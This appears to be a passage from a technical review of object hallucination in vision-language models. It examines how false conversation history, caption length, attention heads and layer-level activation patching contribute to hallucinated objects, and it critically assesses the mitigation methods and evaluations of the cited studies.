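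If the false text causes the wrong answer, weakening its influence should restore the right one. Zhong and colleagues' method, Residual Visual Decoding (RVD), runs the model with and without the conversation history and mixes the scores:

score(y) = α · logit(y | image, question) + (1 − α) · logit(y | image, history, question)

Suppose the scores for "yes" and "no" are 3.0 and 1.0 with a false history, and 0.5 and 2.0 without it. If the scores without the history get a weight of α = 0.7 and the others get 0.3, the mixed scores are 1.25 and 1.7, so the answer changes from yes to no.

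A fixed α would also reduce the weight of useful history. RVD therefore sets α = min(2τ, 1), where τ measures how much the image changes the model's answer to the question alone. τ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the image, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the image changes the answer, the history gets less weight. If the question depends on something said earlier, both predictions are guesses made without the history, so they tend to be similar and the history keeps its weight.

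After false descriptions, RVD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 15.0% to 32.8%, while visual contrastive decoding raised it only to 17.3%. Prompting the model to answer from the image didn't help. Because of the formula for α, RVD is weak when the correct answer is also the one the model would give without the image. For example, if the history describes a yellow banana as green, the model without that history would output "yellow" with or without the image. τ is then close to zero, and RVD relies almost entirely on the run that contains the error.

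RVD also treats true and false parts of the history alike. *Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SGTD, a method that tries to weaken only the false parts. It uses BLIP, a separate vision-language model, to compare each earlier answer with alternatives of the same type, such as other colours. If the alternatives score higher on average, SGTD subtracts 4 from the attention scores of the answer's tokens before the softmax. This multiplies their unnormalized weights by e^−4, or about 0.02.

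SGTD combines this run with an ordinary run and a third run that omits all earlier answers and focuses on the most relevant part of the image. Li and colleagues tested it on MMHalSnowball and on VisDiaHalBench, a set of 5,000 five-turn dialogues.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy (%) | MMHalSnowball: no history | True history | False history | VisDiaHalBench: no history | True history | False history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
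| Ordinary decoding | 71.0 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 30.7 |
| RVD | 71.0 | 83.9 | 32.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 43.4 |
| SGTD | 77.3 | 91.2 | 48.3 | 83.1 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Without the reduced-attention run, SGTD's accuracy after false histories fell to 24.4% on MMHalSnowball and 61.4% on VisDiaHalBench. Attention to the false text therefore causes much of the error. However, SGTD uses BLIP to select which answers to weaken, so it doesn't show that the model can find its own mistakes.

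BLIP's selection of which answers to flag may also explain why SGTD remains far below its no-history accuracy on MMHalSnowball. When Li and colleagues deleted the flagged answers entirely, accuracy after false histories was 46.7%. BLIP would have flagged only about 42% of the false descriptions if deleting a flagged description restored accuracy to 77.3% and accuracy was otherwise about 24%.

Newer models also follow false histories, though to very different degrees. On VisDiaHalBench, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 36.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 80.9% to 54.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 73.5% to 65.2% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

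### Longer text or less left to describe

These results may not apply to single captions, where the model isn't answering a question about something it has already described. Errors late in a caption could come from earlier errors, the length of the text or a shortage of clearly visible things to describe.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues argue that hallucinations depend more on context than on the length of the response. They measured each object's relative position in descriptions of 500 COCO images by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. They then changed the context, either by cropping the image to a central square with about a third of the original area or by putting two sentences describing the image in the prompt and asking for other details. Hallucinations came earlier in both cases, and earlier still as the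 researchers added more descriptive sentences.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a pressure to make descriptions complete, which leads the model to add merely plausible things once it has described what it can recognize. They also propose that having to stay consistent with earlier text without repeating it scatters the model's attention. To support this, they found that attention maps for two hallucinated objects in the same caption were more alike than those for two real ones. However, attention also drifts to the same irrelevant patches late in a caption, so the similarity could be due to where the objects appear in the caption.

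The result with the longer prompt is weaker than it looks because moving text into the prompt makes a false object appear earlier, even if the model writes the same words in the same order. Suppose a 100-token caption has a false object at token 70, a relative position of 0.70. If the first 30 tokens move into the prompt and the rest stays the same, the object is at token 40 of 70, or 0.57. Cropping avoids this problem because it adds no text. It cuts through objects at the edges, which may make them harder to identify, but that would also be an effect of the image rather than of length.

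Another of their results limits how much snowballing can explain. They gave each image five different prompts and counted each hallucinated object once per response. Only about 30% of these hallucinations were objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. If most errors depended on the exact words before them, changing those words should have changed the errors more often. The recurring objects are more likely to come from the image or from associations with the scene, though similar captions could also lead to similar errors.

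### A prefix that calls for detail

Chen and colleagues, who created the multiple-choice benchmark CONCOR, also tested how text without false objects affects what a model writes next. They took 120 COCO images for which LLaVA-1.5-7B's first sentence contained no hallucinated object. After that sentence, they added one of two passages. The neutral passage said that the description continued in an ordinary way without new visual information. The descriptive passage called the scene vivid and richly detailed, with red, blue, green and yellow tones, but named no objects. LLaVA then continued the caption, and the researchers cut both continuations for each image to the same length.

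| | Neutral passage | Descriptive passage |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions | 135 | 195 |
| Hallucinated mentions | 32 | 47 |
| CHAIRi (%) | 23.7 | 24.1 |
| Continuations with a hallucination | 24 of 120 | 38 of 120 |
| CHAIRs (%) | 20.0 | 31.7 |

The descriptive passage led the model to name 44% more objects in the same number of tokens, and about the same share of them were false. The formula used earlier for caption length would predict a rise in CHAIRs from 26% to 36% if errors were independent and every continuation had the average number of mentions. The measured rise, from 20.0% to 31.7%, is only slightly larger, so the extra mentions are nearly enough to explain it.

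The experiment shows that a passage's wording alone can change CHAIRs, even when the passage names no absent object. It provides no evidence that individual mentions became less reliable, but with so few mentions it could easily have missed a five-point change in CHAIRi. Part of the difference may also come from the neutral passage discouraging the model from naming anything new. Because neither passage names an absent object, the experiment doesn't measure snowballing.

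### Errors that begin before the false word

An earlier word can also lead to a hallucination by requiring an object to follow. *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an image shows only a dog, but the model writes that the dog is running "to the house". After "to", the sentence needs a destination. Replacing "house" with another noun might produce another false object, while replacing "to" could avoid the problem.

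TruthPrInt uses a small neural network to predict whether the next object will be a hallucination, based on a middle-layer vector from the token just before it. At a strict setting, the network catches about 20% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. When the network flags an object, the method goes back through the current sentence to the token generated with the least confidence, chooses the next most likely alternative and continues from there. It does this up to five times. If the network still flags the object, the method replaces the object word itself.

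On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 19.6 with greedy decoding to 10.3, and CHAIRi fell from 6.1 to 3.9. In tests with different length limits, the captions named about as many objects as those from other methods, so the improvement didn't come mainly from naming fewer objects.

These results don't show how often the trigger comes before the false word. On MiniGPT-4, CHAIRs was 29.5 with greedy decoding, 16.2 when the method could go back at most one step, and 15.4 when it could go back up to five. The one-step version therefore achieved nearly all the gain, but it also replaces the object word if the warning persists. Comparing it with a version that only replaces the object word would show how much going back contributes.

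### Support from the image and support from the text

A detector could look for snowballing by checking whether an object's support comes from the image or from the text already written. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, start from Bayes' rule. For an object o,

log p(o | image, text) = log p(o | text) + log [p(image | o, text) / p(image | text)]

The first term on the right is the language prior and the last is the image's contribution, so a high probability on the left could come from either.

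VisER doesn't calculate these terms. It estimates the balance between them with a score called visual reliance:

VR(o) = S_img / (S_img + S_text)

S_img is the average similarity between the object's vector and the image tokens, with more weight on tokens that the logit lens decodes as the object. S_text is the average similarity between the object word and the most similar words already in the caption. A second score, visual evidence, measures how well the object fits the image and prompt, and is reduced if the logit lens shows little sign of the object in the image tokens. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores.

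Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give two examples of why both are needed. A hallucinated toothbrush fits the overall context of a bathroom well, but its low visual reliance shows that it is hallucinated. A hallucinated ski has high visual reliance because of poles and a skier-like posture, but the image tokens contain little evidence of a ski.

On COCO, VisER's AUROC averaged 84.9 across four models, while the best of seven other detectors averaged 81.3. Across four more models, the averages were 81.7 and 77.4. The seven don't include token position, which alone scored 83.4 on LLaVA-1.5-7B in a different set of COCO captions. VisER scored 86.2 on that model. Its text score may also partly measure position, because a longer caption has more words to pick the most similar ones from. Similarity doesn't show that an earlier word influenced the model. A real fork mentioned after a real knife also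 gets a high text score.

### Correcting an error or shortening the answer

Stopping a caption early reduces the number of errors whether or not snowballing occurs. Correcting an error reduces the number of later errors only if the first one helped cause them. Suppose a caption names ten objects, and each has a 5% chance of being false until the first error and a 20% chance after it. The expected counts are:

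| | False objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full caption | 0.80 | 9.20 |
| Stopping after five objects | 0.32 | 4.68 |
| Replacing the first false object with a real one | 0.14 | 9.86 |

Of the 0.66 errors that the correction removes, 0.40 are the corrected errors themselves and 0.26 are later ones. If the chance of an error were constant, the correction would not change the expected number of later errors. Counting only the later errors therefore shows whether one error leads to others.

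In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a caption. Later sentences then contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than with greedy decoding. Correcting the third sentence had a similar effect. Shortening a caption, by contrast, also removes real objects, as the AMBER results showed.

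This is more direct evidence of snowballing in captions than the conversation tests, because the later sentences do not answer questions about the original error. However, correcting a sentence may also change other words in it. More concrete wording could keep the model describing visible things, much as the descriptive passage in CONCOR's test led it to name more objects. Replacing error-free second sentences with other error-free ones would show how much the wording alone matters.

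Peng and colleagues also used early correction to train models. Their method, SENTINEL, samples several versions of the next sentence and checks the objects in each with two object detectors. It then trains the model to prefer a version without hallucinations when the caption so far contains none. On Object HalBench, a test of detailed descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 4.3%. It fell almost as far, to 5.3%, when the training pairs came only from the point of the first hallucination in each caption. Training on whole captions with the same amount of data lowered it to 10.1%.

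That pattern fits snowballing, but training changes how the model treats doubtful objects throughout a caption, so it could lower the error rate without stopping earlier errors from causing later ones. A separate result from Chen and colleagues fits snowballing less well. They had LLaVA-1.5 continue the openings of captions written with SID, the contrastive method that produced the fewest hallucinations in their AMBER test. The hallucination rate in the continuations was 22.5%, slightly higher than the 21.3% after LLaVA's own openings. If SID's openings already contain fewer errors, snowballing alone would predict a lower rate.

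## Attention heads that ground objects and heads that drive hallucination

The image and the text already written can influence a later word only through attention heads. Researchers call a head a grounding head if it helps tie an object word to evidence in the image, and a hallucination head if its output makes the model more likely to mention an absent object. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads. What researchers can conclude about them depends on whether they observed the heads' attention, removed the heads or replaced their outputs.

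### Ranking heads by attention to the image

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced the SVAR score discussed earlier. They recorded the share of each head's attention that went to the image while LLaVA-1.5-7B captioned 2,000 COCO images. The captions named 4,397 real objects and 1,842 hallucinated ones. For real objects, the share stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26. In one case, the logit lens decoded the image tokens to words unrelated to their patches in layers 5–18 and to words that fitted in layers 19–26. Jiang and colleagues propose that the model gathers visual information for an object word in layers 5–18 and interprets it in layers 19–26.

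The heads attended to different things for real and hallucinated objects, in addition to the difference in total attention that SVAR measures. When the model correctly wrote "bus", the heads mostly attended to the bus, but when it wrote "people" for an image without any, they attended to several other objects. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the word then receives a mixture of those objects' features. Their method combines attention across heads in the middle layers, and they report that it lowered CHAIRs by up to 24.1 points on average.

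A ranking by attention can only suggest which heads to test. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, explain why. To a first approximation, the image's effect on a word through one head is

effect = Σ_j a_j (g · v_j)

where a_j is the attention weight on image token j, v_j is that token's value vector and g is the direction in which the head's output raises the word's score. The image attention share adds up the a_j and ignores the rest, so a head with a large share can have almost no effect on the word, or even lower its score if the products are negative.

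Suppressing groups of heads is a stronger test. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) ranked the heads within each layer of LLaVA by how much attention they give the image. Suppressing the highest-ranked heads roughly doubled hallucination. Suppressing the lowest-ranked heads reduced hallucination, but the answers got shorter and F1 fell.

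*Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression* (Sarkar, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPIN, which also suppresses heads with low image attention and chooses them again at each step. Sarkar and colleagues report hallucination scores up to 2.7 times lower than those of existing alternatives, with F1 maintained.

### Removing one head at a time

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead chose heads by their effect on the output. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 COCO images, then replayed each caption with one component's output set to zero. The text before each object word stayed the same, so any change in the word's probability came from removing that component. On average, removing a layer's attention affected hallucinated words about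 3.5 times as much as removing its feed-forward network.

Many heads support real and hallucinated words alike, so Yang and colleagues scored each head by the difference:

score(h) = average drop in P(hallucinated object) − average drop in P(real object)

The 20 highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. They gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.35 times for the 20 lowest-scoring heads.

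The score may partly reflect the model's uncertainty. If removing a head lowers a word's logit by 0.4 relative to the alternatives, a word with a probability of 50% drops to 40%, while a word at 95% drops only to 93%. The model tends to be less certain about hallucinated objects, so a head that supports real and hallucinated objects equally could still get a high score. Measuring the change in logits would avoid this problem.

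Yang and colleagues then changed the attention weights in these heads. Reducing the weights on text lowered CHAIRi, and worked better in the selected heads than in random ones. Multiplying the weights on the image by up to 3.5 had no effect. The hallucinations are therefore more likely to come from these heads' attention to text than from too little attention to the image.

One decoding method sets a selected head's attention weights on text to zero whenever they exceed a threshold (0.4 for LLaVA). This reduced CHAIRs from 51.8 to 29.6 for LLaVA and from 40.6 to 35.2 for MiniGPT-4. The heads were selected using COCO images, but the method also reduced LLaVA's CHAIRs from 43.2 to 35.6 on Nocaps, which includes objects outside COCO's classes. Fine-tuning the selected heads and the output layer, with a penalty on text attention, gave LLaVA a CHAIRs of 35.0 on COCO after only 200 steps.

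The choice of replacement matters too, because later layers may never have received an output of zero during training. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the average instead. It studies prompts that give the wrong number of objects, and replaces a head's output at every position with

μ = (1/T) Σ_t H_t

where H_t is the head's output at position t and T is the number of positions. The head's typical output stays, but later layers can no longer tell one position from another by it. The study ranks heads by how often this switches the answer from the prompt's number to the true one, then removes the best 1, 3, 5 or 10 together. This outcome is easier to interpret than a small change in probability, because it counts corrected answers. Yang and colleagues found similar results with zeros and averages.

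### Habits from the base language model

Hallucination heads may attend to text because they did so before LLaVA was trained on images. Yang and colleagues gave the same captions to Vicuna, LLaVA's base language model, with a placeholder instead of the image. The two models' attention maps over the caption had a cosine similarity of 0.84 for the top-ranked hallucination head, compared with 0.63 for the lowest-ranked head.

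Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, found much the same pattern when they removed heads one at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared the 20 heads that most affected hallucinated words with the 20 that least affected them. The ratio of text attention to image attention was 5.1 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, and averaged 2.4 across all heads. Similarity to Vicuna was 0.81 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. Their method shifts attention from text to the image in the sensitive heads and evens out the attention weights.

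The similarity could result from the text preference. A head that attends mainly to text can keep working as it did in Vicuna, while a head that now attends to the image has had to change. Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence from repeating LLaVA's instruction tuning and tracking the heads over 5,000 steps. The attention maps of the top three hallucination heads changed noticeably more slowly than those of the three comparison heads. This supports inheritance from Vicuna for a few heads, but it doesn't show that faster change would have prevented the errors.

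### Patching from a run without the false premise

Removing a head destroys everything it carries. Patching changes only what differs between two runs. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used it on questions with a false premise, such as one that presupposes a fork when the image shows a spoon. The clean run has the same image and a neutral question. They measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer,

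L = log p(false answer) − log p(correct answer)

then copied one head's output from the clean run into the run with the false premise:

importance(h) = L(false premise) − L(false premise, with h from the clean run)

If L is 1.5 and patching a head lowers it to 0.9, the head's importance is +0.6 and it drives the error. If patching raises L to 1.9, the importance is −0.4 and the head reduces the error. Jiang and colleagues averaged each head's importance over 256 examples for each of five models.

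Both kinds of head were mostly in the middle and later layers. The driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total importance as the resisting heads, but that importance was spread over more heads. The top five heads of each kind accounted for 14.0% of the driving importance and 27.2% of the resisting importance.

Jiang and colleagues checked the ranking by setting heads to zero while the models answered questions. Removing driving heads made models follow the false premise less often, and removing resisting heads made them follow it more often. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect. Their method, MACI, removes the driving heads only when a probe on the resisting heads detects a conflict.

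| Model | Followed false premise (%) | Driving heads removed (%) | MACI (%) | Accuracy on neutral questions (%) | Accuracy with MACI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

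The driving heads clearly contribute to the error, but removing them leaves most of it in four of the five models. In the two Qwen models, removal corrects only 5 to 6 answers in 100.

Patching also assigns zero importance to any head that supports "spoon" equally in both runs, even if the correct answer depends heavily on that head. The resisting heads are those that react to the false premise, so they may not be the heads that ground objects in an ordinary caption. Likewise, a driving head may carry a claim from the user's question but play no part when the model hallucinates a fork the user never mentioned.

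### A fix restricted to 32 heads

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) combined attention ranking with ablation in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using captions of 200 COCO images, they ranked all 1,024 heads by how much less each attended to the image at hallucinated objects than at real ones. They then removed shortlisted heads one at a time and measured the change in the log probability of the hallucinated words. They ran the same test on heads outside the shortlist, so a head couldn't qualify on attention alone. The 32 heads with the largest effects came from 19 layers.

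Sandhu and colleagues used these heads in two ways. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, that could change only the selected heads. The training pairs taught the model to prefer a human COCO caption to its own hallucinated one. They also added a decoding penalty based on g, the average image attention share of the 32 heads at the current step. When g is below 0.08, the score of every word in a list of COCO objects changes by

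10 × (g − 0.08)

If g is 0.03, each object word loses 0.5. The penalty can't exceed 0.8, enough to cut the odds of an object word against other words by a little more than half. It is the same for every object, so it makes the model less likely to name any object at that point but can't make it write "spoon" instead of "fork". Because the image's share shrinks as text accumulates, the penalty probably applies more often late in a caption, where hallucinations are more common.

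The table shows the results for 400 other COCO images.

| | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 37.0 | 15.6 | 61.1 |
| Adapter | 26.5 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| Penalty | 31.0 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
| Adapter and penalty | 23.0 | 9.6 | 29.6 |

With both parts, the captions were less than half as long, and recall of real objects fell from 78% to 70%. The human captions used in training are short, so the adapter learned to produce shorter captions as well as to avoid false objects. The penalty alone didn't shorten captions, but its effect on CHAIRi was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.21).

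To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter on random heads, with the same number in each layer. On a separate set of 200 images, the random-head adapter had a CHAIRs score of 40.0, no better than the unchanged model, while the adapter on the selected heads scored 10.0. Training the selected heads evidently has more influence on the captions. But Sandhu and colleagues don't report caption lengths for this comparison. If training the random heads left the captions long, the selected heads may matter partly because they control how much the model writes. The selected-head adapter also scored 26.5 on the 400 images, and chance could not plausibly produce such a large difference from 10.0 between samples of this size.

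Sandhu and colleagues then gave every method the same token limit and added SPIN and visual contrastive decoding.

| | CHAIRs, 64 tokens | CHAIRs, 128 tokens | CHAIRi, 64 tokens | CHAIRi, 128 tokens | Words, 64 tokens | Words, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 28.0 | 51.3 | 10.7 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 84.2 |
| SPIN | 30.3 | 47.5 | 12.2 | 17.9 | 48.8 | 78.2 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 29.0 | 51.0 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 48.8 | 84.0 |
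| Adapter and penalty | 21.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 27.9 | 43.7 |

Neither SPIN nor visual contrastive decoding consistently improved results. SPIN did slightly worse than greedy decoding at 64 and 80 tokens, and at 128 tokens it improved only CHAIRs. Sandhu and colleagues treat this as a result for their own protocol, not as a general assessment of either method.

The relative reduction in CHAIRs from the adapter and penalty grows from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128. Sandhu and colleagues argue that the effect can't come only from cutting captions off. But captions generated under the same token limit can still differ in length. Greedy decoding at 64 tokens (49.5 words) and the full method at 128 (43.7 words) are closer in length, and their CHAIRs scores are 28.0 and 21.5. If errors were equally likely at every word, the shorter length alone would lower 28.0 to about 25. That leaves a gap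 of 3 or 4 points, compared with 14 in the main result. This comparison somewhat understates the method's benefit, because greedy captions cut at 64 tokens contain only the opening, where errors are rarer.

With greedy decoding, raising the token limit can only extend a caption, so CHAIRs can't fall. But the adapter alone scored 22.3 at 64 tokens, 26.5 at 80 and 22.3 at 128, so something besides the limit must have changed between runs. This makes small differences in these tables hard to trust.

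### Suppressing, gating and strengthening heads

SPIN weakens a head's whole output, including anything useful it takes from the image. Causal Route Gating, the method from Cheng and colleagues, splits the output into the part that comes from image tokens and the part that comes from text. The split is exact, because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. The method then uses a gradient to estimate how much each part raises or lowers the score of the word the model is about to write.

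Suppose a head's image part lowers the score of "fork" by 0.4 and its text part raises it by 0.9. Removing the whole head lowers the score by 0.5, while removing only the text part lowers it by 0.9 because the image's evidence against a fork remains. The method intervenes only when the two parts have opposite effects, and it picks the heads in which the text part is most dominant. It cuts the text part by at least half if the text supports the word and the image opposes it, and by at most half if the image supports the word and the text opposes it.

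On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 52.8 to 34.2. Captions became slightly longer and recall rose from 77.3% to 77.8%, so the drop didn't come just from describing less. The POPE gain on the random split is less impressive than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues compare their 90.3% with the same 83.3% sampling result that Xing and colleagues used.

One of their own tests weakens the explanation that hallucination comes from text overriding the image. If that were right, most of the benefit should come from gating heads where text supports the word and the image opposes it. Gating only those heads gave a CHAIRs of 34.7, but gating only the heads with the reverse pattern gave 35.2, almost as good. Reducing the influence of text in these heads seems to help whether or not the text supported the word.

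Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, strengthen heads instead. They found background image tokens, which they call inert tokens, that attract a lot of attention but decode to the same unrelated word, such as "kwiet", in layer after layer. These resemble the image sinks described earlier, but the researchers argue that their test identifies them more precisely. Excluding inert tokens when measuring a head's attention to the image changes how heads rank. A head with 50% of its attention on the image, including 30% on inert tokens, has 20% left for useful patches. It ranks below a head with 35% on the image, including 2% on inert tokens, which has 33% left.

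The method excludes inert image tokens and picks the heads that attend most to the rest, averaged over real objects. It then increases those heads' attention weight on each remaining image token by a multiple of the layer's average weight on that token. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 48.2 to 18.2, with F1 almost unchanged (76.4 and 76.7). On Shikra, CHAIRs fell from 56.8 to 15.8, but F1 also fell, from 75.4 to 71.8. PAI, which doesn't exclude inert tokens, reached a CHAIRs of 23.8 on LLaVA in the same test, so about four-fifths of the improvement is possible without the new ranking of heads.

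Yang and colleagues found that increasing attention to the image had no effect, but they increased it in heads that attend mostly to text. Those heads may extract little useful information from image tokens, however strongly they attend to them.

### Whether the methods find the same heads

Most of the studies place the important heads in the middle and later layers, but this is weak evidence that they have found the same heads. Twenty layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B contain 640 heads, so two methods that each picked 20 of them at random would share fewer than one on average.

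The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues probably match most closely. Both removed single heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the groups of heads they identified have similar ratios of text to image attention. But Sun and colleagues rank heads by their effect on hallucinated words, while Yang and colleagues also subtract the effect on non-hallucinated words and report that interventions work poorly without that step.

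Sandhu and colleagues' shortlist probably contains different heads, because a head's image attention can drop sharply at a false object only if that attention is normally fairly high. Such a head could be a grounding head that fails at that word. *Vocabulary Hijacking* selects heads with high image attention, but its analysis uses the top 450, or 44% of the total, a set so large that it would overlap with almost any other.

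The important heads may also depend on the task. *Intervene-All-Paths* reports that models rely on different pathways for different question-and-answer formats, so one method could select different heads for captions and for yes-or-no questions. But the same heads do matter across different types of false-premise questions. Jiang and colleagues used object questions to find heads that drive hallucination, and removing those heads also cut LLaVA-NeXT's errors from 65.4% to 33.0% on attribute questions and from 67.7% to 47.7% on relation questions. Removing them during captioning would show whether they also contribute when the model mentions absent objects without being asked about them.

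## Tracing hallucination through whole layers by activation patching

Activation patching can test larger units than single heads. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) restored whole attention sublayers and feed-forward networks in five models. They concluded that these components form two pathways, one that grounds answers in the image and one that drives hallucination.

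### Measuring one sublayer's effect

Each question from POPE's adversarial split goes through the model several times. The clean run has the ordinary image. For the noisy run, Liu and colleagues add random noise to every image token before the first layer, which lowers accuracy to about chance. For each patched run, they keep the noise but restore one sublayer's output to its value in the clean run. They then compare

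Δ = logit(correct answer) − logit(wrong answer)

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(noisy)

total effect = Δ(clean) − Δ(noisy)

The indirect effect divided by the total effect is the share of the difference between the two runs that one sublayer restores.

To find the pathways, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 questions about absent objects. The models hallucinated on 12.6–15.9% of them and correctly answered "no" to the rest. For each sublayer, the researchers compared the indirect effect, normalized by the total effect, between correct and hallucinated answers. They kept sublayers with a significant difference of more than 0.3 standard deviations. Those with a larger effect on correct answers form the grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers form the hallucination pathway.

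| Model | Sublayers | Grounding pathway | Hallucination pathway | Share of all sublayers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 | 75 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 11 | 20 | 39 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 | 48 |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 | 47 |

The pathways together contain 26–48 sublayers, a large part of each model. Finding two pathways in every model is also less informative than it sounds, because the method splits sublayers by the sign of a difference and would find two in any model with some clearly positive and some clearly negative differences.

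### Whether the models share a layout

Liu and colleagues report that hallucination components cluster in early layers and at both ends of the network, while grounding components cluster in the middle and later layers. The strongest components only partly fit this pattern. Qwen3-VL's top three hallucination components fit it, since they are all in the last tenth of the network, but Llama's top three grounding components do not, since they are all in the first third.

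Fisher's exact test found no significant difference in layout between any two of the four models, and this is the evidence that they share one. With so few components, the test could easily miss a real difference. For example, if 4 of Qwen3-VL's 12 hallucination components and 4 of InternVL3-8B's 6 were in the first half of the network, the shares would be 33% and 67%, but the p-value would be about 0.32.

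The models' effect profiles showed little similarity when compared layer by layer, with correlations ranging from −0.33 to 0.24. The two InternVL3 models were no more alike than models from different families. Liu and colleagues infer that the two-pathway organization arises in training and doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but these results don't establish that the models share an organization.

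### Redundancy within a pathway

Liu and colleagues also restored all the components of a pathway together and compared the joint effect with the sum of the components' separate effects. For example, if three components have effects of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 when restored separately but 0.9 when restored together, the ratio of the joint effect to the sum is 0.9/2.4, or about 0.38. Across all models, pathways and answer groups, this ratio averaged 0.32 and never exceeded 0.69. They conclude that the components carry overlapping information.

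Components that act in a chain would also give a low ratio. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a component's clean output already reflects the clean outputs of the layers before it. If one sublayer affects the answer only through a second one, restoring either has the same effect, and restoring both has no more effect than restoring one.

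Effects with opposite signs also lower the ratio, because Liu and colleagues add up the absolute values of the individual effects. For example, four independent components with effects of 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.5 have a joint effect of 0.2, but their absolute values add up to 2.0, so the ratio is 0.1 without any redundancy. This could matter a lot for the hallucination pathway, where 25–63% of the individual effects were positive.

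### The polarity flip

Liu and colleagues found that grounding components push towards the correct answer when the model is right and towards the wrong one when it hallucinates, which they call a polarity flip. The table shows the average indirect effect of a single component, measured on 400 questions per model. Positive numbers indicate a push towards the correct answer.

| Model | Grounding, correct answers | Grounding, hallucinated answers | Hallucination pathway, correct answers | Hallucination pathway, hallucinated answers |
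|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.59 | −1.08 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +0.51 | −0.31 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.83 | −0.31 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.67 | −0.28 | −0.46 | +0.09 |

Much of the flip follows from the experiment's design. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which activations restore the clean run's behaviour. When the model hallucinates, the clean run gives the wrong answer, so restoring its activations should favour that answer.

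Suppose Δ is 0 in the noisy run, and a sublayer always restores 40% of the difference in Δ between the clean and noisy runs. If Δ in the clean run is 3 for a correct answer and −1 for a hallucinated one, the sublayer's effects are +1.2 and −0.4. The sign changes even though the sublayer works the same way in both cases.

The noisy run may make the flip even more likely. A model that always answers no also scores 50% on a balanced set of questions. LLaVA-1.5 mostly answered no when Yin and colleagues gave it noisy images. If the model already rejects the absent object in the noisy run, restoring activations from a hallucinating run will tend to make the answer worse.

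The selection rule also contributes to the gap between the two groups in the second test, because it selected sublayers for the grounding pathway that had larger effects on correct answers than on hallucinated ones. But the rule uses normalized effects, so it doesn't determine the size of the gap in the table. The more informative part of the finding is that the same sublayers carry both right and wrong answers, which the design didn't guarantee.

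Liu and colleagues interpret the flip as a language prior redirecting what the grounding components encode. But the clean and noisy runs differ only in their image tokens, so a sublayer that carried only a text-based prior would have about the same output in both, and its indirect effect would be close to zero. When restoring a sublayer shifts the output toward a hallucinated fork, the real image must have contributed something that the noise removed. The same flip would occur if the encoder represented a spoon as a fork.

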